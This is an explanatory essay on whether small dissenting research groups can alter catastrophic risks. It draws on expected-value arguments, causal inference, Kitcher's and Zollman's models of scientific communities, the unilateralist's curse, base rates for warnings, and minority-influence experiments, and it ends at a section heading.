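# Whether small dissenting research groups can change the course of catastrophic risks

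## What a small dissenting group is, and what it would take for one to matter

A small dissenting group is a handful of researchers who publicly hold that some risk is much larger, or much smaller, than most relevant experts think. The risks are usually catastrophic, meaning that they could kill or ruin people on a very large scale. Well-known dissenters include the physicist Leo Szilárd, who feared atomic bombs before most of his colleagues did; the biologists whose doubts about their own gene-splicing experiments led to the Asilomar conference of 1975; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argued early that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Admirers believe that a few such people can change whether a catastrophe happens. Critics reply that most such groups are wrong, and that people remember the few that were right.

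Some catastrophic risks are also existential: they carry a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual sense. In the early paper *Existential Risks* he counts a conventional world war, or a decade of Nazi-style rule, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. The boundary is less crisp than it looks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to judge an event by what it turned out to destroy or by how far it lowered humanity's prospects at the time. (If an event cuts the odds of a good future from 90% to 10% and humanity then gets lucky, was that an existential catastrophe?)

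Expert consensus is what most specialists in a field believe at a given time, as recorded in surveys, assessments or official reviews. This definition assumes that people can identify the specialists. A contributor to the forum thread *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* doubts that they can for AI risk. The contributor argues that technical AI researchers are perhaps the best candidates, but that their job is to make local progress, which takes a different skill from forecasting where the whole field will go. When nobody agrees on who the experts are, it is also unclear who is dissenting from them.

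### Kinds of dissenter

Some dissenters say that experts underrate a danger, and if they are wrong they have produced a false positive, a warning of a danger that was not real. Others say that experts exaggerate a danger, and if they are wrong they have helped to produce a false negative, a real danger that people missed or left alone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey paper about AI, warns that scepticism could delay the response to AI risk, as it did with climate change, and that undue alarm could make people miss opportunities. False positives also make the next warning harder to believe. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, points out that when COVID-19 arrived, many people still remembered how critics had accused Britain of overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009.

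Standing matters as well as direction. Meyer, who studies warnings about war, found that the most effective warners tend to have the personal trust of decision-makers, a good record of earlier analysis, a grasp of what those decision-makers care about and a broadly similar political outlook, and are willing to take professional risks. An eminent insider who breaks ranks starts with most of that list. An outsider may have only the willingness to take risks. So the same claim, with the same evidence behind it, can fare quite differently depending on who makes it. (Insiders can still pay for it: the US Navy fired Captain Brett Crozier after he copied too many people into his warning about the virus aboard his aircraft carrier.)

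Sociologists also distinguish holding an unpopular view from fighting for it. Delborne (2008), in *Transgenes and Transgressions*, studied two biologists, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, who reported genes from engineered crops in Mexican maize. In Delborne's account, they began as contrarians, who present a finding that contradicts the mainstream view in the hope of changing it. Colleagues and others then attacked their credibility, and Delborne counts only their response to those attacks as dissent. A dissenter can respond within the ordinary rules of scientific argument, by gathering evidence and allies, or can respond politically, by demanding changes in how science relates to the public. Moore and Strasser (2022) define dissent more narrowly still, as "organized and visible opposition to existing technopolitical arrangements". The looser usage, which requires only holding the minority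 view publicly, suits the study of catastrophic risk better because it includes people whom nobody attacked. A dissenter can be wrong under any of these definitions, and Delborne says explicitly that contrarians "need not be 'right'".

A dissenting group is also different from what political scientists call an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines that as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy aim. A dissenting group may share all of these among its own members and still lack the recognition. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviewed the research on such networks, and Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, takes from Cross's work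 five conditions under which they tend to persuade:

- the issue is uncertain and politically salient;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- the field has respected numbers, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions;
- they arrive early, or while the question is still technical;
- they are credible, and more united than their rivals.

Arriving early is the easiest condition for a small group to meet, but gaining credibility is hard because the group's rivals include most of the field.

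### The argument from large stakes

Why would anyone expect so few people to matter? The best-known argument multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. At roughly a century per life, that makes 10^16 future lives. Cut the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8, and the expected gain is 10^8 lives, a hundred times a million. (Bostrom assumes here that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live. Someone who rejects either assumption gets a much smaller number.)

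The other half of the argument concerns neglect. Someone who joins fifty people working on a problem can probably still find an important question that nobody has studied, which is unlikely if fifty thousand people already work on it. Bostrom suggests that funding analysis of existential risks may currently be the most cost-effective way to reduce them. Taken together, the two halves make one more small group seem like good value for money.

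An invented example, with far smaller stakes than Bostrom's, shows how much depends on the other factors. Suppose a group warns of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, and there is a 10% chance that it will happen unless somebody acts. Decision-makers have a 10% chance of hearing the warning and, if they hear it, a 20% chance of acting on it. If they act, there is a 5% chance that they avert a catastrophe that nobody else would have averted. The product of these four probabilities is 1 in 10,000, so the group would save 100,000 lives in expectation. If it costs $40 million over its lifetime, that is $400 per expected life saved.

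Now suppose that people can also do harm by acting on a false alarm, say by holding back a useful medicine, and that this harm equals a million lives.

| Chance of being right | Chance of being heard | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Lives saved, less harm from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100,000 | $400 | 82,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 10,000 | $4,000 | −9,800 |
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 | $4,000 | 8,200 |
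| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | $40,000 | −980 |

In the simple product, a tenfold drop in any factor has the same effect. Once the harm from false alarms is included, it matters a great deal which factor drops. A smaller audience reduces both the good and the harm a group does, whereas a lower chance of being right can make the group harmful on balance. With these numbers, that happens below about a 2% chance of being right, however many people listen.

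If Bostrom's 10^16 replaces the billion, the cost of a false alarm becomes negligible compared with the stakes, and so does any tenfold discount. This makes the argument appealing but also suspicious, since it would justify backing almost any group with almost any theory. Backfire still matters, however large the stakes, because a warning, or work done because of it, can increase the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a weatherman who warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people on the shore. Spectators travel to watch it, and some of them drown. If the invented group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting the catastrophe and a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing it, the group is a bad investment at any stakes, and a worse one as the stakes grow.

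Another weakness in the argument is that neglect is partly evidence about who is right. Specialists may neglect a danger because they have not thought about it, or because they have thought about it and found little risk. So the neglect that makes an extra group look valuable should also make us less confident that the group is right, unless there is an independent reason why specialists would have missed the danger.

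### Four questions, and an invented case

The four factors in that product correspond to four questions about any actual group: was it right, was it heard, did anyone act differently because of it, and did that change the outcome? *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) breaks up warnings about war similarly, and examines why officials notice and accept some of them but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. A group can succeed at one step and not the next. According to Meyer, many experts, among them the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, are content for officials to have "heard and understood" them, and do not press for action.

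Imagine five plant pathologists who warn that a new strain of wheat rust, a fungus, will survive ordinary spraying and could cause a famine. Most specialists think spraying will control it. The agriculture ministry buys resistant seed, the rust arrives, and there is no famine.

*Right?* Later greenhouse tests show the strain killing sprayed wheat of the old variety, so yes.

*Heard?* The minister's advisers summarised the report for her. Yes again.

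The ministry bought the seed, but its officials had already tentatively planned the same purchase to raise yields, and they estimated a 50% chance that it would have gone ahead anyway. The "acted on" criterion therefore counts as half met.

*Outcome changed?* Agronomists estimate a 20% chance of famine with the old seed (a dry summer would probably have stopped the rust) and 4% with the new. Without the five, the chance would have been halfway between, at 12%, instead of 4%. Their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, is 8 percentage points of famine risk. That is a fine achievement for five people, though much less than saving the country, which newspapers would credit them with.

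The good harvest does not refute the warning. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how a prediction of disaster can prompt the precautions that make it false. Suppose a flood has a 40% chance if forecasters announce no risk, and each percentage point they announce prompts enough dike-building to lower the chance by half a point. If they announce 40%, the true chance becomes 20%, and if they announce 20%, it becomes 30%. A reader of the post observes that there is usually a forecast that stays correct after people respond to it, which here is about 27%. The post recommends conditional predictions, such as "40% if nobody builds dikes". A dissenting group should be scored on predictions of this kind, though many groups never state the condition.

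### The missing comparison

In the invented case the agronomists simply supplied the figure for the world without the five pathologists. Real cases come with no such figure. The statistician Paul Holland stated the difficulty in general form. In Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the effect of a treatment *t* on some unit *u*, compared with a control *c*, is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

where Y_t(u) is the outcome if *u* gets the treatment and Y_c(u) the outcome if it does not. Nobody can observe both for the same unit. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. When the unit is the world in 1945 and the treatment is a few physicists, only one of the two terms ever becomes visible.

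Success makes the problem worse, because a catastrophe that was averted leaves the same trace as one that was never coming. Fineberg (2013), in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, lists the invisibility of success among the reasons why prevention is hard to practise. People feared that the Y2K bug would make computers fail when the year 2000 began, and they still argue about whether repairs averted a disaster. *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* raises a difficulty for the view that the repairs did so, which is that some countries did not invest seriously in them.

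That question leads to one of Holland's two ways round the problem, which is to estimate an average effect across many cases, some with the treatment and some without, rather than the effect in a single case. Haas and his fellow contributors tried a version of this by comparing countries where expert communities were active with countries where they were not. It works less well for global risks, because there is only one ozone layer and countries copy each other. Holland's other way is to assume that things behave alike enough for one observation to stand in for another, as a scientist does with well-understood laboratory equipment.

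Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone, and governments later restricted them. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates an atmosphere in which ozone-destroying gases grew steadily instead, and reports very large ozone losses at every latitude. This is about as good as evidence on a prevented catastrophe gets, but it only compares regulation with no regulation. An atmospheric model cannot show how long it would have taken someone else to notice the danger if Molina and Rowland had worked on something different, because that depends on people.

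### Remembered and forgotten warnings

Suppose that a hundred groups warn of a hundred different catastrophes, and five are right. Historians write about four of the five, because people like stories about warnings that came true, and two of the other ninety-five, because they were colourful. Someone who reads these histories learns about six groups, four of which were right. But the base rate, how often such groups are right across all cases, was one in twenty. This is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some filter without seeing the ones that did not.

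Meyer found a widespread tendency in the literature on warnings to overestimate how many real warnings there were, and to portray the people who gave them as truthful, prescient and doomed to be ignored. *Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, takes its historical cases from people who "proved prescient", as Garber (2017) puts it in his review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. From those cases Clarke and Eddy derive a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors for spotting future disasters, including that the predicted event has never happened before and that the predictor has an off-putting personality. Both factors may well be common among people whose correct warnings were ignored, but they may be just as common among cranks, and we can't tell the two groups apart by studying only people who turned out to be right.

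There is a smaller error in the other direction, because a group whose warning prevents a disaster may be remembered for raising a false alarm. A count of mistaken groups may therefore include some that were right, though nobody knows how many.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that dissent helps a research community under stated assumptions, but not that any real community meets those assumptions. Experiments come closest to solving Holland's problem, because the experimenter randomly assigns people to face a dissenting minority or not and can compare the two groups' averages. But these experiments measure whether strangers change their minds over about an hour, which is very different from a ministry changing its policy.

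Only case histories trace a warning from the claim to the outcome. They are also the evidence most distorted by survivorship bias, and Cross found that most studies of epistemic communities look at a single case. Counts of past warnings correct that bias if they include the failures. They provide evidence about whether groups were right, but little about whether anyone acted because of those groups.

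Surveys show how many experts share a concern at a given date. If the number rises after a group starts warning, the group may have persuaded people, or everyone may have been responding to the same events. Before the facts are known, studies of a group's errors and of how it treats outside criticism can change one's estimate of how likely it is to be right. They cannot settle the question, since an insular and self-important group may still have noticed a real risk.

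## Formal models of when dissent helps a research community

A research community can do better if some of its members work on a theory that is probably wrong. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues for this with a fable about chemistry. At noon one day in 1787, Antoine Lavoisier performs an experiment that lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises that of his own theory from 0.49 to 0.51. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on the phlogiston theory that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's when they hear the result. No chemist has made a mistake, but at each stage the community has no one working on a theory that is almost as likely to be true as its rival.

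### Dividing the labour

Kitcher does the sums for a simpler choice, between two methods of finding a molecule's structure. At most one of the methods will work, and method 1 is the better bet. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Each extra person adds less than the one before. Take 20 researchers, with p = 0.6 for method 1, p = 0.3 for method 2 and k = 0.2. (The formula is Kitcher's and the numbers are only illustrative.)

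| People on method 1 | People on method 2 | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 64.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 29.4% |

The first person to move from method 1 to method 2 lowers method 1's chance of success by about 0.2 percentage points and raises method 2's by about 5.4. The best split is 12 people on method 1 and 8 on method 2. With 20 people, at least one should work on method 2 unless method 1 is roughly 40 to 50 times as promising.

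The answer changes if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considers a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If eight people are enough to reach a method's maximum chance of success on such a curve, a lone dissenter on method 2 adds only 1.3 percentage points, while four add 15 and eight add the full 30.

Kitcher argues that vanity is enough to make some scientists take the less promising job. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. On the first curve, someone who shares method 1 with 19 others has a 2.9% chance of the prize, and could raise it to 5.4% by switching. People keep switching until the split is 15 and 5, which is nearly as good as the ideal. On the critical-mass curve, someone who switched alone would cut her chance from 3% to 1.3%, so nobody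 switches, but three people who switched together would get about 3.2% each. Kitcher therefore sees a use for laboratory heads who can take their staff with them. The same reasoning suggests that a small dissenting group can be worth much more than the same people dissenting one at a time.

Theories are harder than methods, because a community can settle on a false theory without noticing. For two rival theories with probabilities q1 and q2, Kitcher's condition for dividing the labour is roughly

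p·u2 > (q1 − q2)·u1.

Here u1 is the value of everyone having worked on the true theory, −u1 is the value of everyone having worked on the false one, and u2 is the smaller value of splitting up and then settling the question. The chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it is p. If p is 0.5, u1 is 100 and u2 is 50, the left side is 25. In the phlogiston fable the right side is 2, so the chemists should split up. If the favoured theory has a probability of 90%, the right side is 80, and they should all work on it.

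Most dissenting groups are closer to that second case, which counts against them. But Kitcher's payoffs treat the two errors as equally bad, and for catastrophic risks they usually aren't. Suppose the favoured theory is that some danger is negligible, and that everyone being wrong about this means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. Then unanimity is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, while splitting up is still worth 25. So a theory with a 10% chance of being true can deserve some researchers if overlooking it would be terrible.

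Kitcher's argument is about who should work on what, and he distinguishes pursuing a theory from believing it. He thinks it was not a bad thing that Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, although Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist for so long. He also thinks it was good that the geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Each man's community had reason to want him, although only du Toit was right. The argument can justify paying five people to study an unlikely danger, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe them.

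### Networks that agree too soon

Kitcher's researchers know the odds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in work published in 2007 and 2010, asked what happens when a community has to learn them, and he used a model that the economists Bala and Goyal had introduced. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who choose between two drugs:

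1. Everyone knows that drug A works half the time. Drug B works either slightly more often or slightly less often than that, and the doctors don't know which. (In fact it works 50.1% of the time, and the doctors think the alternative is 49.9%.)
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. She prescribes B if her belief is above 0.5, and A if it is below.
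3. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients, and sees her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to.
4. Everyone updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and chooses again.

A run ends when every doctor prescribes A, or when all of them are nearly certain that B is better. In the first case the doctors cannot correct their mistake, because they learn nothing more about B once nobody prescribes it.

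A little bad luck can be enough to make doctors give up B. Suppose one doctor gives B to 1,000 patients and it works for 480 of them. B's true success rate is 50.1%, and a result at least this poor turns up about one time in ten. By Bayes's rule, any doctor who sees only this batch should multiply her odds on B by about 0.85. A doctor who was 52% confident in B drops to 48% and switches to A. Any other doctor using B who saw the batch and had been less than 54% confident also switches.

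If the doctors form a ring, in which each hears only from the two beside her, only three of them see a misleading batch of results about drug B. Some of the others go on prescribing B and produce evidence that can later persuade those three to return to it. In a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, all the doctors see the misleading batch at once. Zollman found that complete networks settle faster than rings but more often settle on the wrong drug.

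His historical example is the peptic ulcer. Researchers had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria might cause ulcers. In 1954 a prominent specialist called Palmer found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most of the field dropped the idea. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. The field went wrong without anyone behaving badly, because Palmer's study was careful and almost everyone believed it.

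Stubbornness can have the same benefit as a sparse network. When Zollman gave his agents strong initial opinions, an unlucky batch of results no longer moved everyone, and some agents kept testing the unpopular option. Complete networks then became the most reliable, because everyone eventually saw all the evidence. But when he made agents both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. In these models, disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for agents to test both options and then ends.

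### How hard the question has to be

Zollman's 2007 model posed a very hard problem because at most about ten agents had to choose between two options that differed by a tenth of a percentage point. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model over a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times each. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage falls below two percentage points when drug B works 51% of the time and disappears by 52.5%. The advantage is larger when each doctor has fewer patients, because small samples mislead more often.

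Larger communities also need isolation less. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, they find the better drug in 99.12% of runs on the complete network and in every run on the ring, but this takes an average of 20 rounds on the complete network and 1,977 on the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the ring, but over most of the range they found no difference in reliability, and the ring was slower.

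Reduced communication helps when there are few researchers, little data and theories that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to scarce data by sharing less of it. They would rather a field require more evidence before it drops a theory, or include some people who keep testing the unpopular option while everyone continues to share results. The second remedy is a better argument for dissenters than Zollman's original result, because the dissenters stay in contact with the field. A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which agents sometimes try the option they think worse, gives it some support. If they do this often enough, complete networks beat rings, although that effect also fades when the problem is easy. Connected networks also did better in a model by Holman and Bruner, where some agents are biased and simply try to persuade the others.

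Later work has looked for other ways to keep a field diverse for a while. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, agents who copy a randomly chosen solution better than their own can outperform agents who always copy the best one. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever produces diversity can also do harm by slowing a community's agreement on a theory that works. This delay matters more when there is limited time to avert a danger.

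Research on catastrophic risks seems to have the features that make dissent helpful, in that the researchers are few, the data are poor and the rival views are difficult to separate. But it differs seriously from Zollman's model, in which doctors get 1,000 new results every round and a stubborn minority is useful only because it keeps producing such results. Researchers cannot run repeated trials of a nuclear war. A dissenting group resembles the useful minority in the model if it finds partial tests, such as a small-scale experiment or a forecast that could fail next year. It does not help the others find out who is right if it only restates its argument each year.

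### When one group can act for everyone

In Kitcher's and Zollman's models, a mistaken dissenter mostly wastes effort. But some dissenters can do direct harm because they can act without persuading anyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The details soon become widely known.

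Suppose 20 independent groups could each take a harmful step, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 64%. This can happen even when no group is selfish or biased, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic of the 20 estimates, and the more estimates there are, the more the highest one tends to exceed the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

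In their own model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error, and the agent goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all 20 groups rely on the same data and the same argument, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case the 64% drops back to 5%.

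The curse applies to acts that any party can carry out alone and that affect everybody, such as publishing a method for making a pathogen, starting a weapons project or releasing an engineered organism. The problem is worst when the act is irreversible. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, which many others could have done but hadn't, and rabbits became a major pest there. Acts that can be undone cause a milder problem, since undoing them takes resources. The opposite problem arises when any party can block something good, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto.

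The unilateralist's curse does not apply to a warning that has no effect until officials accept it. If twenty groups raise the alarm, a ministry can still compare their reasons before acting. The curse also does not apply to someone who quietly studies an unpopular theory. But some warnings reveal information that is itself dangerous. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might make a bomb of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on such a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project.

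Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. One way to follow it is to pool data and discuss them before acting, though this fails when the data are dangerous to share. Another is for each agent to assume that all the others have decided against acting, since only then does her own decision change the outcome. She then asks what she would believe if that were so. In an example where the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

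Critics think the principle of conformity would have prevented a lot of good. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support the principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, and it seems strong for something like an unpopular surgical technique. It seems much weaker for something that could be catastrophic, like a new pathogen, because the historical record cannot include any act that wiped out the people who would have recorded it.

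### How far to trust a warning

An official who hears a dissenting warning usually can't judge the science herself, but she can ask how often such warnings are right. Suppose that 1% of the proposed dangers that most specialists dismiss are real, and that a dissenting group warns about 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 such dangers, 100 are real, and the group warns about 80 of them. It also gives 495 false alarms about the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 575 warnings are right, so the official should put the chance that any one of them is right at about 14%.

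All three inputs are invented, and only counts of past warnings can supply better ones. The answer is much more sensitive to some of them than to others:

| Base rate | Real dangers caught | False alarms | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |

A group that never misses a real danger is hardly more believable than one that misses a fifth of them. A group that cuts its false alarms from 5% to 1% becomes three times as believable. For an outsider, then, it is more useful to know what a group has looked at and declined to worry about than to know how many dangers it has spotted. (The same arithmetic is a reason for a group to doubt its own belief that it has unusual influence over the future, since very few groups do.)

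If a second group with the same record independently reaches the same conclusion, the 14% rises to about 72%. The figure should barely change if the second group was persuaded by the first, or by the same essay.

Whether 14% is enough to act on depends on the cost of the precaution, C, and the loss it would avert if the danger is real, L. Acting is worth it, on average, when the probability of the danger exceeds C/L. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $20 billion, the threshold is 5%, and the official should act even though the warning is probably false. If the precaution costs $5 billion, the threshold is 25%, and she should not act. People who argue about whether a dissenting group is "right" often don't compare the probability with this threshold, so they can disagree about what to do even when they agree about the probability.

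An investigation is usually the cheapest precaution. Suppose it costs $10 million and, if the danger is real, has a one-in-ten chance of leading somebody to avert the $20 billion loss. It would then avert $2 billion on average, so it is worth funding if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 0.5%. At 14%, the official should pay for the investigation even if she rejects the $5 billion programme that the dissenters want. Kitcher's argument also supports letting people pursue an unlikely theory without asking the rest of the world to believe it.

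The rule works only if L is the loss that the precaution would actually avert, minus any new harm it causes. If L is human extinction, nearly any warning passes the test, the same problem as in the argument from large stakes.

### Dissent that damages inquiry

The harms from mistaken dissent discussed so far are wasted effort, rash acts and false alarms. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that dissent can also damage the research itself. Their main case is climate science, where researchers have lost research time to answering the same refuted objections repeatedly, sometimes before Congress. Biddle and Leuschner also suspect that scientists who expect an attack choose safer topics or state their conclusions too weakly.

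They propose four conditions which, taken together, are enough to make dissent from a hypothesis harmful in this way:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science;
- the dissenting research breaks the field's established standards;
- it protects producers from false alarms by exposing the public to missed dangers;
- the producers and the public who bear these risks are largely different people.

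Their clearest example of the second and third conditions is research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government linked it to harm, and none of those funded by industry did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. By contrast, Biddle and Leuschner think that equally bad research attacking Einstein's account of simultaneity does no damage, because no powerful interest has a use for it.

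Because of the third condition, this account applies to people who deny a danger but not to people who exaggerate one. A group that campaigns against a harmless chemical puts the cost on producers, so the account does not apply to it, however poor its research is. This exclusion seems wrong if the concern is wasted time and intimidated scientists, because alarmists can cause both.

A reply, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, offers a way to correct this. It argues that severe consequences and non-scientific agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to damage inquiry, though they can make the damage easier to do. On this view, the core problem is skewed science combined with effective publicity. This version treats both directions alike, and it gives an outsider two fairly concrete things to check in a dissenting group: whether it chose its methods to get the answer it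 wanted, and whether its publicity claims more than its evidence supports.

Someone still has to judge which science is skewed, and the obvious candidates are the specialists the dissenting group disagrees with. They would have judged badly in the case of ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

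## Experiments on whether a minority can change minds

An official who hears from a dissenting group usually also hears from many more people who think the group is wrong. Psychologists have studied a simplified version of this situation since the 1960s. They plant a few people among ordinary volunteers to give the same odd answer, and count how many of the volunteers adopt it. They also run sessions without the planted minority for comparison.

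### Blue slides

In 1969 Moscovici et al. showed blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were stooges, and asked them to name the colour. In some groups the stooges called every slide green, and in others they called two thirds green and the rest blue. *Minority Influence*, a 2016 review by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, reports that the four real volunteers said "green" 8.42% of the time when the stooges were consistent, 1.25% when they were inconsistent, and 0.25% when there were no stooges. So a consistent minority had a real effect, although more than nine in ten of the volunteers' answers were still correct.

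Each volunteer then took a seemingly unrelated test alone, with discs that ranged from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent minority started saying "green" at bluer discs than the control group did. The shift was stronger among people who had never said "green" in front of the others. Serge Moscovici, the psychologist who led this work, called the process conversion. In his theory, people refuse to side openly with a deviant minority, but they look harder at the object to see whether the minority might be right, and this changes how they see it. He thought that people facing a majority instead worry about why they disagree, go along in public, and don't really reconsider the object.

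Moscovici and Lage tested the second half of this theory in 1976 by adding groups in which four stooges faced two volunteers.

| Who called the slides green | "Green" answers from volunteers | Shift on the private colour test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent majority | 40.16% | No |
| Inconsistent majority | 12.07% | No |
| Consistent minority | 10.07% | Yes |
| Inconsistent minority | 0.75% | No |
| Nobody | 1.22% | (baseline) |

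Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) admit in *Studies in Social Influence* that the private test had a weakness, since people who have heard "green" all session may say it simply because the word comes to mind easily. So they measured afterimages instead. After looking at a colour, people briefly see its complement on a white screen, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. The volunteers, 46 women at the University of Paris, did not know this, and the stooge never named an afterimage that they could copy. Each volunteer watched blue slides with one stooge who always said "green". The experimenter told some of them that 18.2% of earlier participants had agreed with the stooge, and told others that 81.8% had. Hardly anyone in either condition said "green". But the afterimages reported in the minority condition, unlike those in the majority condition, moved towards red-purple,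 and moved further after the stooge left the room.

If this were right, a lone dissenter could change what people literally see. It probably isn't right. The journal published two replications in the same issue. In one, Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. In the other, Sorrentino, King and Leo looked only at minorities, and found it only in volunteers who were suspicious of the experiment. Martin later pointed out that the original "blue" slide let through a good deal of green light. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages moved the opposite way, again whether or not the stooge had a majority behind her. The likeliest explanation is that a strange remark makes people stare harder at the slide, whoever makes it. (The original figures were also a little fragile. The minority condition happened to start with the lowest average score of the three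 conditions and the majority condition with the highest, so chance alone would tend to bring them back together.)

### Direct and indirect agreement

A single experiment with a few dozen students is weak evidence either way. Wood et al. (1994), in *Minority Influence*, combined 97 experiments on minorities. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) explain in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* that volunteers showed small or moderate agreement with minorities, about equally whether they answered in front of them or privately. They agreed more only on indirect measures, where they were mostly unaware that their answers had anything to do with the minority's message. People often summarise the results as showing that minorities change what people think in private and not what they say in public, which isn't quite accurate.

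Suppose a minority argues that corporations are mainly responsible for pollution. Researchers can measure its influence directly by asking people whether they agree. To measure it indirectly, they might ask whether individuals are mainly responsible and count a "no" as a success for the minority. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct questions, whether people answered publicly or privately, but no more on indirect ones. So people seem reluctant to admit even to themselves that they agree with a minority, as well as embarrassed to be seen agreeing with one.

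This is a problem for a dissenting group that wants a particular decision, because a decision is one of the most direct measures of influence. The minister in the wheat-rust example might reject the five pathologists' warning and still become more willing to fund seed banks. That would be real influence, but it would be hard to trace, and the minister might sincerely deny it.

The identity of the minority also mattered. When experimenters described it statistically, for example as the 18% of the population who held some view, volunteers agreed with it about as much on direct questions as on indirect ones. Their direct and indirect answers differed when the minority was an unusual social group, such as an international feminist group that organised night marches. In one of the 1996 experiments, students who defined themselves partly in opposition to a minority group moved away from their own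 opinion on an issue when they learned that the group shared it. A disliked group can lose supporters for a cause just by endorsing it, which is a mild form of backfire.

### Firm or merely rigid

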